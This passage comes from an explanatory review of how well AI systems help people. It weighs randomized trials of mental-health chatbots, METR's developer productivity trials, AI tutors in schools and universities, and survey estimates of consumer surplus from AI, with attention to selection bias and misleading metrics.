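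That interval is consistent with a modest benefit from longer access. The extension also came after most women had stopped using the system, so it tested only whether late use helps. The first few weeks of use may still have been essential. Even with these limits, the experiment is much better evidence than the usual comparison of heavy and light users.

The women seem to have kept some of what they learned. After six months, those offered Mindsurf followed a sleep routine on about 2.4 days a week, compared with 2.0 in the waiting group. They also did more breathing exercises and set boundaries with other people more often. Some habits faded, such as writing about thoughts and feelings, which was up by 0.84 days a week after two months but only 0.26 after six.

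A further analysis attributed between 34% and 48% of the improvement in mental health to better sleep and healthier behavior. This estimate is less certain, because the researchers measured mood, sleep and behavior in the same surveys. A woman who feels less anxious will probably sleep better, so the improvement in mental health may have caused some of the improvement in sleep.

Low retention isn't a sign of success either, since a useless app would also lose its users. A retention curve doesn't show whether people left after learning a breathing exercise or gave up in the first week.

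Mindsurf's retention figures understated the app's benefit to the women in this trial, but another common metric, the change in users' wellbeing over time, would have overstated it. On a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100, the waiting women rose from 31 to 38 over six months without the app. Regression to the mean would predict this rise, since the researchers had selected them for being distressed. Women offered the app finished 4.6 points higher than those who waited. A company that surveyed only its own users before and after would have claimed a gain of nearly 12 points, about two and a half times the real effect.

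### Self-reports and the wait

Almost all of these outcomes are the women's own accounts of how they felt and what they did. The exceptions are two short tasks with a prize draw for good performance. In one, participants counted zeros in a grid, and in the other they named the color of words such as "depression" as quickly as they could. Women offered the app were faster at naming colors after one month, but across the three surveys neither task showed a significant improvement. Angelucci and colleagues cite the color task as evidence that the women weren't simply giving the answers researchers wanted, but one temporary gain is weak evidence for that. The tasks don't contradict the questionnaires either, because people can become less depressed without getting better at counting zeros.

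As a more direct check, the researchers told a random fifth of respondents at the end of the last survey that they expected the app to improve wellbeing, then asked some of the questions again. Women who had the app didn't give more positive answers after hearing this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift nearly as large as the app's measured effect.

The promise of a free app in a few months may also have led some women in the waiting group to put off looking for other help, and so to do worse than they would have without the promise. About 15% of the group had seen a therapist in the month before each survey, so they weren't increasingly postponing care. But the trial had no third group that wasn't promised the app, so it can't show how these women would have done without that promise.

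A bigger limitation is that one group got a new product, a sense that someone was helping, exercises, a diary and an AI agent, while the other got none of these. The trial gives good evidence that Mindsurf helped, but the exercises might have helped as much without the AI.

### Smaller trials against a waitlist

The best-known result in this field comes from a trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks, or to join a waitlist. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns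 related to eating disorders by 19%.

The headline figures from a randomized trial can still be before-and-after comparisons. The Therabot percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. In Mexico, such improvement made up more than half of the total rise in wellbeing. The randomized result is the difference between Therabot users and the waitlist, which must be smaller than 51% if the people waiting also improved.

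In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks about students' moods and suggests short activities, many of which involve other people, such as complimenting someone. For six weeks, half the students had the app and the other half waited for it. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, who also led the favorable experiments on AI companions, advises the company and owns shares in it.

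By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher on positive mood. They also gained slightly more in belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell slightly faster. The app had no significant effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress. The significant differences in trend had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the 11 measures in the paper's summary. That correction may be too harsh for measures that overlap this much, but the results need to be replicated, preferably by researchers who hold no shares in the company.

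Two of the Flourish results could not have been detected without a control group. Students who had the app scored about the same on mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of meaning, relationships and self-acceptance) at the end of the trial as at the start. Students without it declined over the semester, though the decline in flourishing was only marginal. A before-and-after survey of users would therefore have found no benefit, while the randomized comparison found a small one. Before-and-after figures overstate a product's benefit when people join at a low point, but they can understate it when users' circumstances are about to get worse.

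Cachia and colleagues concede that comparing users with a waitlist can't separate the effects of the app's content from those of taking part in something and feeling supported. They rely partly on written comments, in which 58% of participants spontaneously described better overall wellbeing. Like other testimonials, these comments can mislead, because a student whose mood would have improved anyway may well credit the app.

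### Therapy bots against ordinary chatbots

A general chatbot is a tougher comparison, since many people already have one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned people to three groups for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot based on brief, solution-focused therapy. Another had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third received no intervention. The analysis covered 147 people, none of whom were in psychiatric treatment.

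On the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, ChatMind users improved 2.7 points more than people who did nothing, and ChatGPT users 2.5 points more. Both differences were statistically significant, but smaller than the 3.3 points that the researchers cite as the smallest change patients would usually notice. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on a second depression scale, anxiety or wellbeing.

The two chatbots did about equally well, but the trial was too small to establish that they are equivalent. The 95% interval for the difference between them on the PHQ-9 runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.2 in ChatGPT's. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people completed all their sessions, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group. More than a third of participants didn't complete the final survey. Participants also tended to view AI favorably already, and some had joined through a wellbeing app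 owned by ChatMind's parent company.

A pilot study, *GenAI-DBT* (2026), got the opposite result on persistence. It gave each of 45 university students a chatbot based on dialectical behavior therapy (which teaches skills such as mindfulness and handling strong emotions), a general chatbot or a static web page. Students kept to the program in 71% of weeks with the specialized chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general chatbot. Students' messages also became more positive with the specialized chatbot than with the general one. But the groups differed less on the broader questionnaires than on engagement or the tone of messages. With about 15 students in each group, the pilot could have missed even a fairly large difference in benefit.

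### Web pages and workbooks

Researchers have so far found it hard to show that conversational programs have an advantage over written self-help. In *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (2024), Foran, Kubb and colleagues tested Zenny, which offered 40 modules on topics such as relaxation and relationships through WhatsApp. Zenny's replies were scripted, so it was much less flexible than current chatbots. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which owns WhatsApp. The team randomly assigned 949 Americans to Zenny and 396 to an active control, a choice of three free wellness websites from reputable organizations.

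After about a month, wellbeing rose by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the Zenny group and by 5.6 points in the website group. The difference was far from statistically significant. Yet within the Zenny group, people who chatted on more days improved more, and people who were more satisfied with the program improved even more. Foran and colleagues take this as a sign that engagement was crucial.

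The trial doesn't support that conclusion. People chose how often to chat, so improvement may have led to more frequent use, as it may have with Ash. Other measures of use, such as messages sent and modules completed, weren't significantly related to the change in wellbeing. Only 42% of participants answered the final survey. Many people assigned to Zenny never messaged it, which would have diluted any advantage it had. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show whether both programs helped or neither did.

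*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared Limbic Care, a generative AI app that teaches CBT through conversation, with a digital workbook covering the same curriculum. The six-week trial recruited 540 American adults with raised symptoms of anxiety or depression. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms of anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

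Limbic, the company behind the app, employed researchers on the study, and it deserves some credit for a trial whose results reflected poorly on its product. The randomized comparison with the workbook group showed no overall advantage in symptoms. Without that group, the company could have reported impressive usage and falling symptoms. It could also have said, truthfully, that people who chose the app's AI-guided sessions had larger reductions in anxiety, but those people had selected themselves. High use suggested an advantage that the app didn't have, whereas low use in Mexico had hidden a benefit.

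| Trial | AI system | Comparison | People | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelucci and colleagues | Mindsurf | Waitlist | 1,964 | 6 months | Mental health better by 0.29 SD on average |
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot | Waitlist | 210 | 4 weeks | Larger falls in symptoms |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish | Waitlist | 486 | 6 weeks | Small gains in positive mood and belonging, none in depression |
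| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind | No intervention, or ChatGPT | 147 | 3 weeks | Better than nothing on one depression scale, no better than ChatGPT |
| Foran and colleagues | Zenny (scripted) | Wellness websites | 1,345 | 1 month | No difference |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Limbic Care | CBT workbook | 540 | 6 weeks | No difference in symptoms |

### Better than what?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the trials compared chatbots with different alternatives. Suppose that depression scores fall by 2 points among people on a waitlist, by 4 among people given a good workbook, and by 4.5 among people given a chatbot. The chatbot's benefit is then 2.5 points compared with waiting and 0.5 points compared with the workbook. A trial of a few hundred people would easily detect the 2.5-point benefit but probably miss the 0.5-point one.

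The relevant figure depends on what the user would otherwise do. The comparison with waiting is close to the right one for a woman in Mexico who can't afford a therapist and wouldn't look for a workbook. A clinic that already hands out workbooks needs to know whether the chatbot improves on them. Someone who already talks to ChatGPT about her problems would want to know whether a specialized app is worth switching to.

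Fewer trials compare AI with people. One trial in Hong Kong compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline among 124 people over two weeks, measuring depression and anxiety. If the nurses were effective, finding no difference would be a good result for the chatbot, unlike in a trial against a waitlist. But a small trial can also find no difference because its estimates are imprecise.

That trial is one of 14 that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*. Across 6,314 people, generative chatbots reduced problems such as depression and anxiety by an average of 0.30 SD, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 0.59. The average is similar to the Mexican result, but effects varied widely. The predicted effect in a new setting ranges from −0.85 to 1.67, from serious harm to an improvement few treatments achieve. Some trials compared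 the chatbot with a waitlist, and others with routine care or educational material. The average is therefore little help in deciding whether a particular chatbot is better than a particular alternative.

### Need, structure and skills

The choice of comparison group can't fully explain why the trials' results differ. The control group in the French trial also had no assigned activity, yet the people told to have daily personal conversations with AI became lonelier. Participants' initial distress may also matter. The Mexican women were in distress, while the French participants came from the general adult population, and people with few symptoms have little room to improve. Within the Mexican trial, mental health improved by 0.21 SD among women who began with mild distress, 0.42 SD among those with moderate distress and 0.28 SD among those with severe distress. But raised symptoms aren't enough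 to give AI an advantage over other help, since people in the Limbic trial had them too.

Another difference is that Mindsurf has a structured method, while the French participants just talked. This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. ChatMind's structured sessions did no better than ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. In the combined analysis of 14 trials, chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support had larger effects than those that helped with specific tasks. That comparison is observational, because the trials differed in many other ways, but it provides little support for the idea that structure explains the difference.

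The idea that fits best is that people benefit from skills they can practice without the app. This would explain why the Mexican women stayed better after they stopped using Mindsurf, why Limbic's workbook did as well as its chatbot when both taught the same techniques, and why a single 20-minute conversation in the UK advice trial had no lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies. If this is right, AI may help mainly by teaching skills to people who would never open a workbook, and a trial that gives everyone a workbook can't measure that benefit.

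No trial has tested the idea directly. A direct test would give everyone the same chatbot and teach CBT exercises to a randomly chosen half of them. Limbic's trial instead kept the skills the same and varied the conversation. The trial comparing ChatMind with ChatGPT comes closest, but the products differ in much more than the skills they teach, and the trial was too small to detect a modest difference between them.

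## Do workers and students gain as much as they report?

Workers who use AI tend to report saving a lot of time. The only study known to have compared such reports with measured times for the same people found that programmers in early 2025 believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A later trial suggests that AI now makes programmers faster, but it couldn't establish by how much because many were unwilling to work without AI. The usual figures for students can also mislead, because students who solve problems with an AI tutor may not be able to solve them alone.

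### What workers report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for a study led from Google and Google DeepMind. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes this checking as offsetting some of the gains. The seven-hour figure may or may not already subtract checking time, depending on how each scientist estimated the savings.

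Technical workers report even larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 software engineers, academics, founders and others. The median respondent said AI made them about three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

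AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because they take on different tasks once AI makes those tasks faster. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on analysis. With AI, she does the same analysis in 30 hours and spends the other ten building dashboards that would have taken her 80 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she can truthfully report that she is three times as fast. But she would never have built the dashboards without AI, and if they are worth no more to her project than eight extra hours of analysis, the value of her week has risen by at most a fifth.

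Self-selection may also have inflated these answers, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been the keenest to do so. METR's own staff responded at a much higher rate and reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the organization's earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

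Researchers can also estimate gains from records of work instead of relying on workers' memories. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding tool Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that they finished the assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the staff's overall gain, because they cover only the work that people chose to do with the tool, and doing that work ten times as fast doesn't make someone ten times as productive overall.

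Surveys have generally shown larger gains than experiments have. People may exaggerate, but better tools could also explain the difference, because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. A fair test needs reports and measurements from the same people doing the same work. METR knows of only one study that collected both, its own trial from early 2025.

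### The early-2025 trial

The trial ran from February to June 2025 and involved 16 experienced open-source developers. Developers submitted a description of each task before starting it. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for that task, and they recorded how long it took. Each developer worked under both conditions, and random assignment made the two sets of tasks alike on average. If developers had chosen when to use AI, they would probably have used it for the tasks that suit it best, and a comparison of AI tasks with other tasks would have partly measured that choice.

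Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On average, the developers thought AI had cut their time by roughly a fifth, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. The evidence that they were mistaken is much stronger than the evidence of a slowdown, because the interval only just excludes zero but is far from a saving of a fifth.

The economist Anders Humlum, commenting on the trial in Fortune, noted that earlier research on AI and productivity had relied on self-reports or on narrow, self-contained tasks, whereas many real tasks aren't as easy as typing into ChatGPT. The difficulty of real tasks could explain the slowdown, but not why developers failed to notice it. Perhaps the time seemed shorter because waiting for an AI and correcting its code takes less effort than writing the code.

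The 19% figure comes from 16 people using tools far worse than today's, so it isn't reliable evidence about programming with AI now. The finding about self-reports may hold up longer, because the participants were skilled professionals judging their own work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. According to METR (2026), it covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. As in that trial, the developers submitted their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

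| Developers | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a time saving, but both intervals include zero. METR calls its data an unreliable signal and thinks the true savings are probably larger because of which developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer admitted avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

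Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes each and the other four to 40, saving her 27% of her time overall. If she doesn't submit those four because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial's estimate will be only 5%. The trial will also underestimate the saving if the developers who gain most from AI don't enroll.

This argument assumes only that developers can tell which tasks AI helps them with more. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's average effect by 40 points, which is some reason to doubt that they can, but someone can be wrong about the average and still be right that AI helps more with one task than with another.

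Unfinished tasks probably add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they tended to abandon the slowest ones, the completed tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers worked on a second task while an AI agent was busy with the first, which made it hard to measure how long either took, and some said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they used AI.

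METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people, so the refusals don't only reflect how much developers value AI. METR still thinks developers were probably getting more of a speedup by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

Self-selection made the Illinois wellness program appear to save money, although it had no measurable effect on medical costs. In this trial, self-selection probably hid a benefit, even though the trial was randomized. Randomization made the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submitted and finished, but it couldn't account for the tasks they didn't submit or finish.

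### Time saved at someone else's expense

Even an accurate count of hours saved can miss the effects on the people the work is for. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes one of the first randomized trials of AI in teaching. The teachers saved time, but their students found AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important, and felt less motivated to learn. A survey of those teachers would have recorded the time saved but missed the effect on students.

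That drawback may be avoidable. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of research relevant to schools, found that teachers who used AI to prepare lessons spent less time planning without any loss of lesson quality. But the quality of a lesson plan is a proxy for what students learn.

### What students can do without the AI

If a student solves more problems with an AI tutor, she may have learned more, or the tutor may have done more of the work. Her practice scores look the same in both cases, so researchers have to test her without the AI to find out which happened.

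Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with Turkish high school students, which Ramirez (2026) recounts on the website Live in the Future. The students practiced math in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the curriculum. One group had a version of GPT-4 that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, another had a version that guided them through problems instead of solving them, and a control group had neither. Everyone then took the same exam without AI.

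| | Practice problems, compared with control | Exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guiding version | 127% better | About the same |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both versions worked and that the guiding one worked extremely well. But on the exam, the other version did harm, and the guiding version produced no visible gain in what students could do alone, even though it had more than doubled their practice scores. Practice scores were a bad proxy for what students had learned. Selection bias can't explain this, because the students didn't choose their version.

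Fesler and colleagues found much the same across the 20 papers they could find with strong causal evidence. AI improved students' math practice, programming and writing while they had access to it, but its effects were mixed when students were tested without it. A November update, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counts 52 such papers, though only five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools.

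Students may misjudge how much they have retained, but they don't always overestimate it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gave some students access to AI during a learning session and forbade it to others. A single session raised the scores of students without AI by 1.02 SD, and access to AI added about a quarter of that amount. Yet the students with AI didn't rate their own knowledge any higher, so their self-assessments didn't reflect the gain.

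Some of that gain may not be learning, because students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules on the test at the end of the first session. But the result is in line with 14 other experiments, in which the average gain was 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29).

### The 5 percent problem

Companies that sell educational software often report test scores, which are much better evidence than practice scores or satisfaction ratings, but those scores may not cover every student who was given the program. Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), an article by the education adviser Laurence Holt, collects results for several online math programs. Khan Academy, a popular practice website, found a gain of 0.26 SD in a study of 99 school districts. Studies of DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL found gains of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.14 SD. All four figures cover only students who used the program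 as recommended.

The headline gain of 0.26 SD is for students who used Khan Academy for at least 30 minutes a week, and 4.7% of students did. If the program caused that entire gain and nobody else gained anything, the average gain across all students would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01 SD. A district buying the software for everyone would be wrong to expect an average gain close to 0.26 SD.

Even the 0.26 may be too high for the 4.7%, since students who practice every week are likely to be those who would have done well anyway. Holt quotes a teacher in Oakland who points out that motivated students are more likely to choose Khan Academy. Teachers matter too, because a teacher who builds a program into her lessons may be better organized in other ways. In one study of the program Zearn, frequent users were more likely to believe they could improve at math. The researchers concluded that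 the program had improved the students' attitude, but students who already believed this would also have practiced more.

However, Holt also cites Ken Koedinger, an expert on educational technology, who says there is solid evidence that how much students practice directly affects how much they learn.

Studies of AI tutors now report figures for frequent users too. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a math practice website with an AI tutor, among 6,000 middle school students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay warns that the keener students might have scored higher even without Goblins. Half the students reached the two-problem threshold, but this is weak evidence that Goblins solves the 5 percent problem, because the threshold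 requires little practice and only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

### An AI tutor that students rarely consulted

Oreopoulos and Low have since tested Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in a randomized trial reported in *One Click Away* (2026). Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers. They ran the trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo during daily math sessions for students who had fallen behind. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in most schools included other math software.

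Being in a chosen grade raised math scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practiced more. The average gain per term is statistically significant, but the average gain per year narrowly misses significance. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include students who had caught up and left the sessions. By the second year, about 61% of the sampled students in the chosen grades were still attending. Dividing the second-year effect by that share gives about 0.14 SD for a full year of participation.

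In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the company's founder, says that 0.14 is the number he wants "to anchor on." This is much sounder than the earlier 0.26 because it comes from a random choice of grades, not from comparing diligent students with the rest. But the division that produced it assumes that students who had left the sessions no longer benefited from them. If some still benefited, 0.14 is too high. The gap between 0.14 and 0.26 also reflects more than selection bias, since the Tennessee students were all behind in math and many of the students they were compared with had other software.

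The 0.14 also measures the effect of the whole program, and the AI tutor may have contributed little to it. Students gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, while an earlier study of Khan Academy without the tutor found gains of about 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used the platform most efficiently. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test scores can be explained without the AI, though they can't rule out that it helped.

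Records of students' messages suggest that the tutor played a small role. In the second year, 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, which a company could report as near-universal adoption. But the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, but this didn't detectably increase use.

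Oreopoulos and Low also had to avoid a selection problem that could have hidden some of the benefit. Students leave the remedial sessions when their scores improve enough, so if the program works, the students it helps most leave first. An analysis of those who remain would then compare the program's slowest learners with a control group that has lost fewer of its improving students. The researchers therefore kept following everyone who had ever attended, though this made almost no difference to the estimate.

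### A university tutor that seemed to lower grades

The University of Maryland asked for a trial before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in fall 2025. The assistant was based on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructors selected. The study covered 2,379 students.

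Where instructors taught sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 SD, which isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. Students with access also took part much less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions (0.90 SD less in sections of the same course). Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced activities that help students learn.

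It's hard to see how the assistant could have done so much damage when so few students used it. Bartanen, an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and that about 40% of those did so only once. If the whole effect came through use, the effect on users would be 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD, which would take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class. Bartanen argues that a result like this lacks face validity.

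The offer could have affected students who never opened the assistant. An instructor who promotes an official AI tool may lead students to think that using ChatGPT is fine too, and Liu and colleagues point to the wider use of AI around the university. Chance is another possible explanation, because there were only thirty instructors, and each one grades differently and decides how many online quizzes to set. A few strict graders in one group could produce a sizable gap in grades, and a few instructors who set little online work could produce one in recorded participation.

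Comparing users' grades with non-users' wouldn't show whether the assistant helped, because students with the lowest high school grades were generally more likely to use it. Users would probably have gotten lower grades than non-users even if it had helped them. The usual worry about Khan Academy is the opposite, that keen students do most of the practice.

The trial also did little to test tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

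### Trials with larger gains

Some trials that Oreopoulos and Low describe have found much more. In one, Harvard undergraduates had two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one from an AI tutor built for the course. They learned about twice as much from the AI tutor, according to a test taken immediately afterwards. In another, in Ghana, two school sessions a week with Rori, a math tutor that students reach through WhatsApp, raised scores by about 0.36 SD.

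*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). The researchers measured it mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students couldn't get help from AI. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. It concluded that AI and human tutors were equivalent, meaning that it could rule out a difference in learning gains of more than a quarter of a standard deviation. One kind of tutor could still be somewhat better.

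AI can also help students without conversing with them. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which an algorithm chose the order of practice problems for each student. This raised exam scores by about 0.15 SD, which the paper equates to six to nine months of schooling. Such conversions deserve little weight because they vary between studies. The organization that commissioned the Goblins study equated 0.11 SD to three months, and at that rate 0.15 SD would be about four months.

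The gains may be larger in these trials partly because students had less choice about using the AI. The Harvard students had a whole lesson with the AI tutor, and the Ghanaian students had set times for their sessions, whereas students in Tennessee and Maryland decided whether to ask the AI for help. Educational software also tends to have larger effects where it replaces especially weak teaching, so the same tutor might help students more in an understaffed school than in a well-staffed one.

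These explanations come from comparing trials that differ in many ways, and one experiment suggests that more use isn't enough to improve learning. Oreopoulos and Low recount that American elementary school students spent only minutes a week on a literacy program that adapts to each child. When researchers assigned human tutors to encourage some of the students, those students used the program more but didn't learn to read any better.

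## Do good ratings and continued use show that people benefit?

Good ratings and continued use show that people like an AI system or find it convenient. That is some evidence of benefit, but people can like and keep using things that do them little good. Newer measures, such as changes in mood during a conversation or a model's score on a wellbeing benchmark, are meant to measure benefit more accurately. So far there is little evidence that any of these figures predicts how users' lives go later.

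### The case for trusting users

Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, an approach called revealed preference. On this view, an adult who keeps choosing a product knows more about her own life than a researcher with a questionnaire. She may have first tried a chatbot out of curiosity, but by the two-hundredth visit she has seen plenty of its answers and can judge whether they are worth her time. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says its goals align with its users', because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them.

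Wellbeing questionnaires also miss much of what people want from AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American users and found that 83% used AI to look for information, 54% for writing and only 22% for self-expression. A man who gets a chatbot's help to contest a parking fine may get what he wanted without feeling more satisfied with his life overall. He has still benefited, according to theories of wellbeing that count fulfilled desires. And when programmers turn down paid work because they would have to do half of it without AI, AI is probably worth something to them.

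This is a serious argument, but continued use is weak evidence of how large the benefit is. A free chatbot takes little time and effort to use, so people will keep using it even if it helps them only slightly. To find out how much they value it, researchers need something like a price.

### What people would want to be paid to give up AI

Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, proposed finding that price by asking people how much money they would accept to go without a product. The answers give an estimate of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They argue that, in principle, changes in consumer surplus measure changes in wellbeing better and more directly than GDP does, especially for digital products that cost little or nothing.

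The 2026 study applied this method to generative AI. It asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a single sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Because the amounts were random, people offered $10 were similar on average to people offered $200, and the share refusing each amount shows how demand falls as the price rises. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers:

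probability of accepting $p = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the data determine α and β. The median valuation is the payment that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, from $0 to $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payment for a month without AI | $98.00 | $124.50 |
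| Median payment | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the 2025 median as $2.27.) For comparison, it cites an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. In an earlier article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put the American consumer surplus at $97 billion for 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, but that the growth came from new users and the average user valued AI slightly less than in March.

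The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users put a very high value on AI. In March 2026, 12% of users refused $500. The calculation treats them as accepting exactly $500, so they contribute about 0.12 × $500 = $60, or nearly half of the $124.50 mean. A higher cap would have raised the mean further. If every user had valued AI at the median, the total would have been about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. Half of users said they would give up AI for a month for about $12 or less, though it may well be worth a great deal to some people.

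All of these answers were hypothetical. Nobody received the money or lost access to AI, so people who refused $500 gave up no real money. The sums also cover all AI tools together. Users had 2.6 products on average, and someone who could switch to Gemini would presumably accept much less to give up ChatGPT alone.

Unlike most observational metrics, the method avoids the usual selection bias because it doesn't compare users with non-users. Each person compares her life with AI to her life without it, which is the right comparison. But she has to imagine the month without AI, and people can be as bad at this as the programmers in METR's first trial were at judging how much time AI saved them.

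### Dependence and regret

The payment someone wants for giving up a tool can also rise because she has come to depend on it. Suppose a woman's writing would earn 7 out of 10 without AI. After a year of using AI, she produces work worth 7.5 with it but would manage only 5 alone because she is out of practice. She will want to be paid for the 2.5 points she would lose by giving it up, even though AI has improved her writing by only half a point compared with never having used it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate doesn't account for "digital addiction" or lost expertise. They also found that regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users. Regular users may benefit more, depend more on AI, or both.

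People also choose things they later regret. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that wants to make its users better off but can observe only their behavior. Users' choices in the moment sometimes conflict with what they actually want, so they can spend a long time on the platform and get very little from it. In this model, more engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on what the platform changed to produce it.

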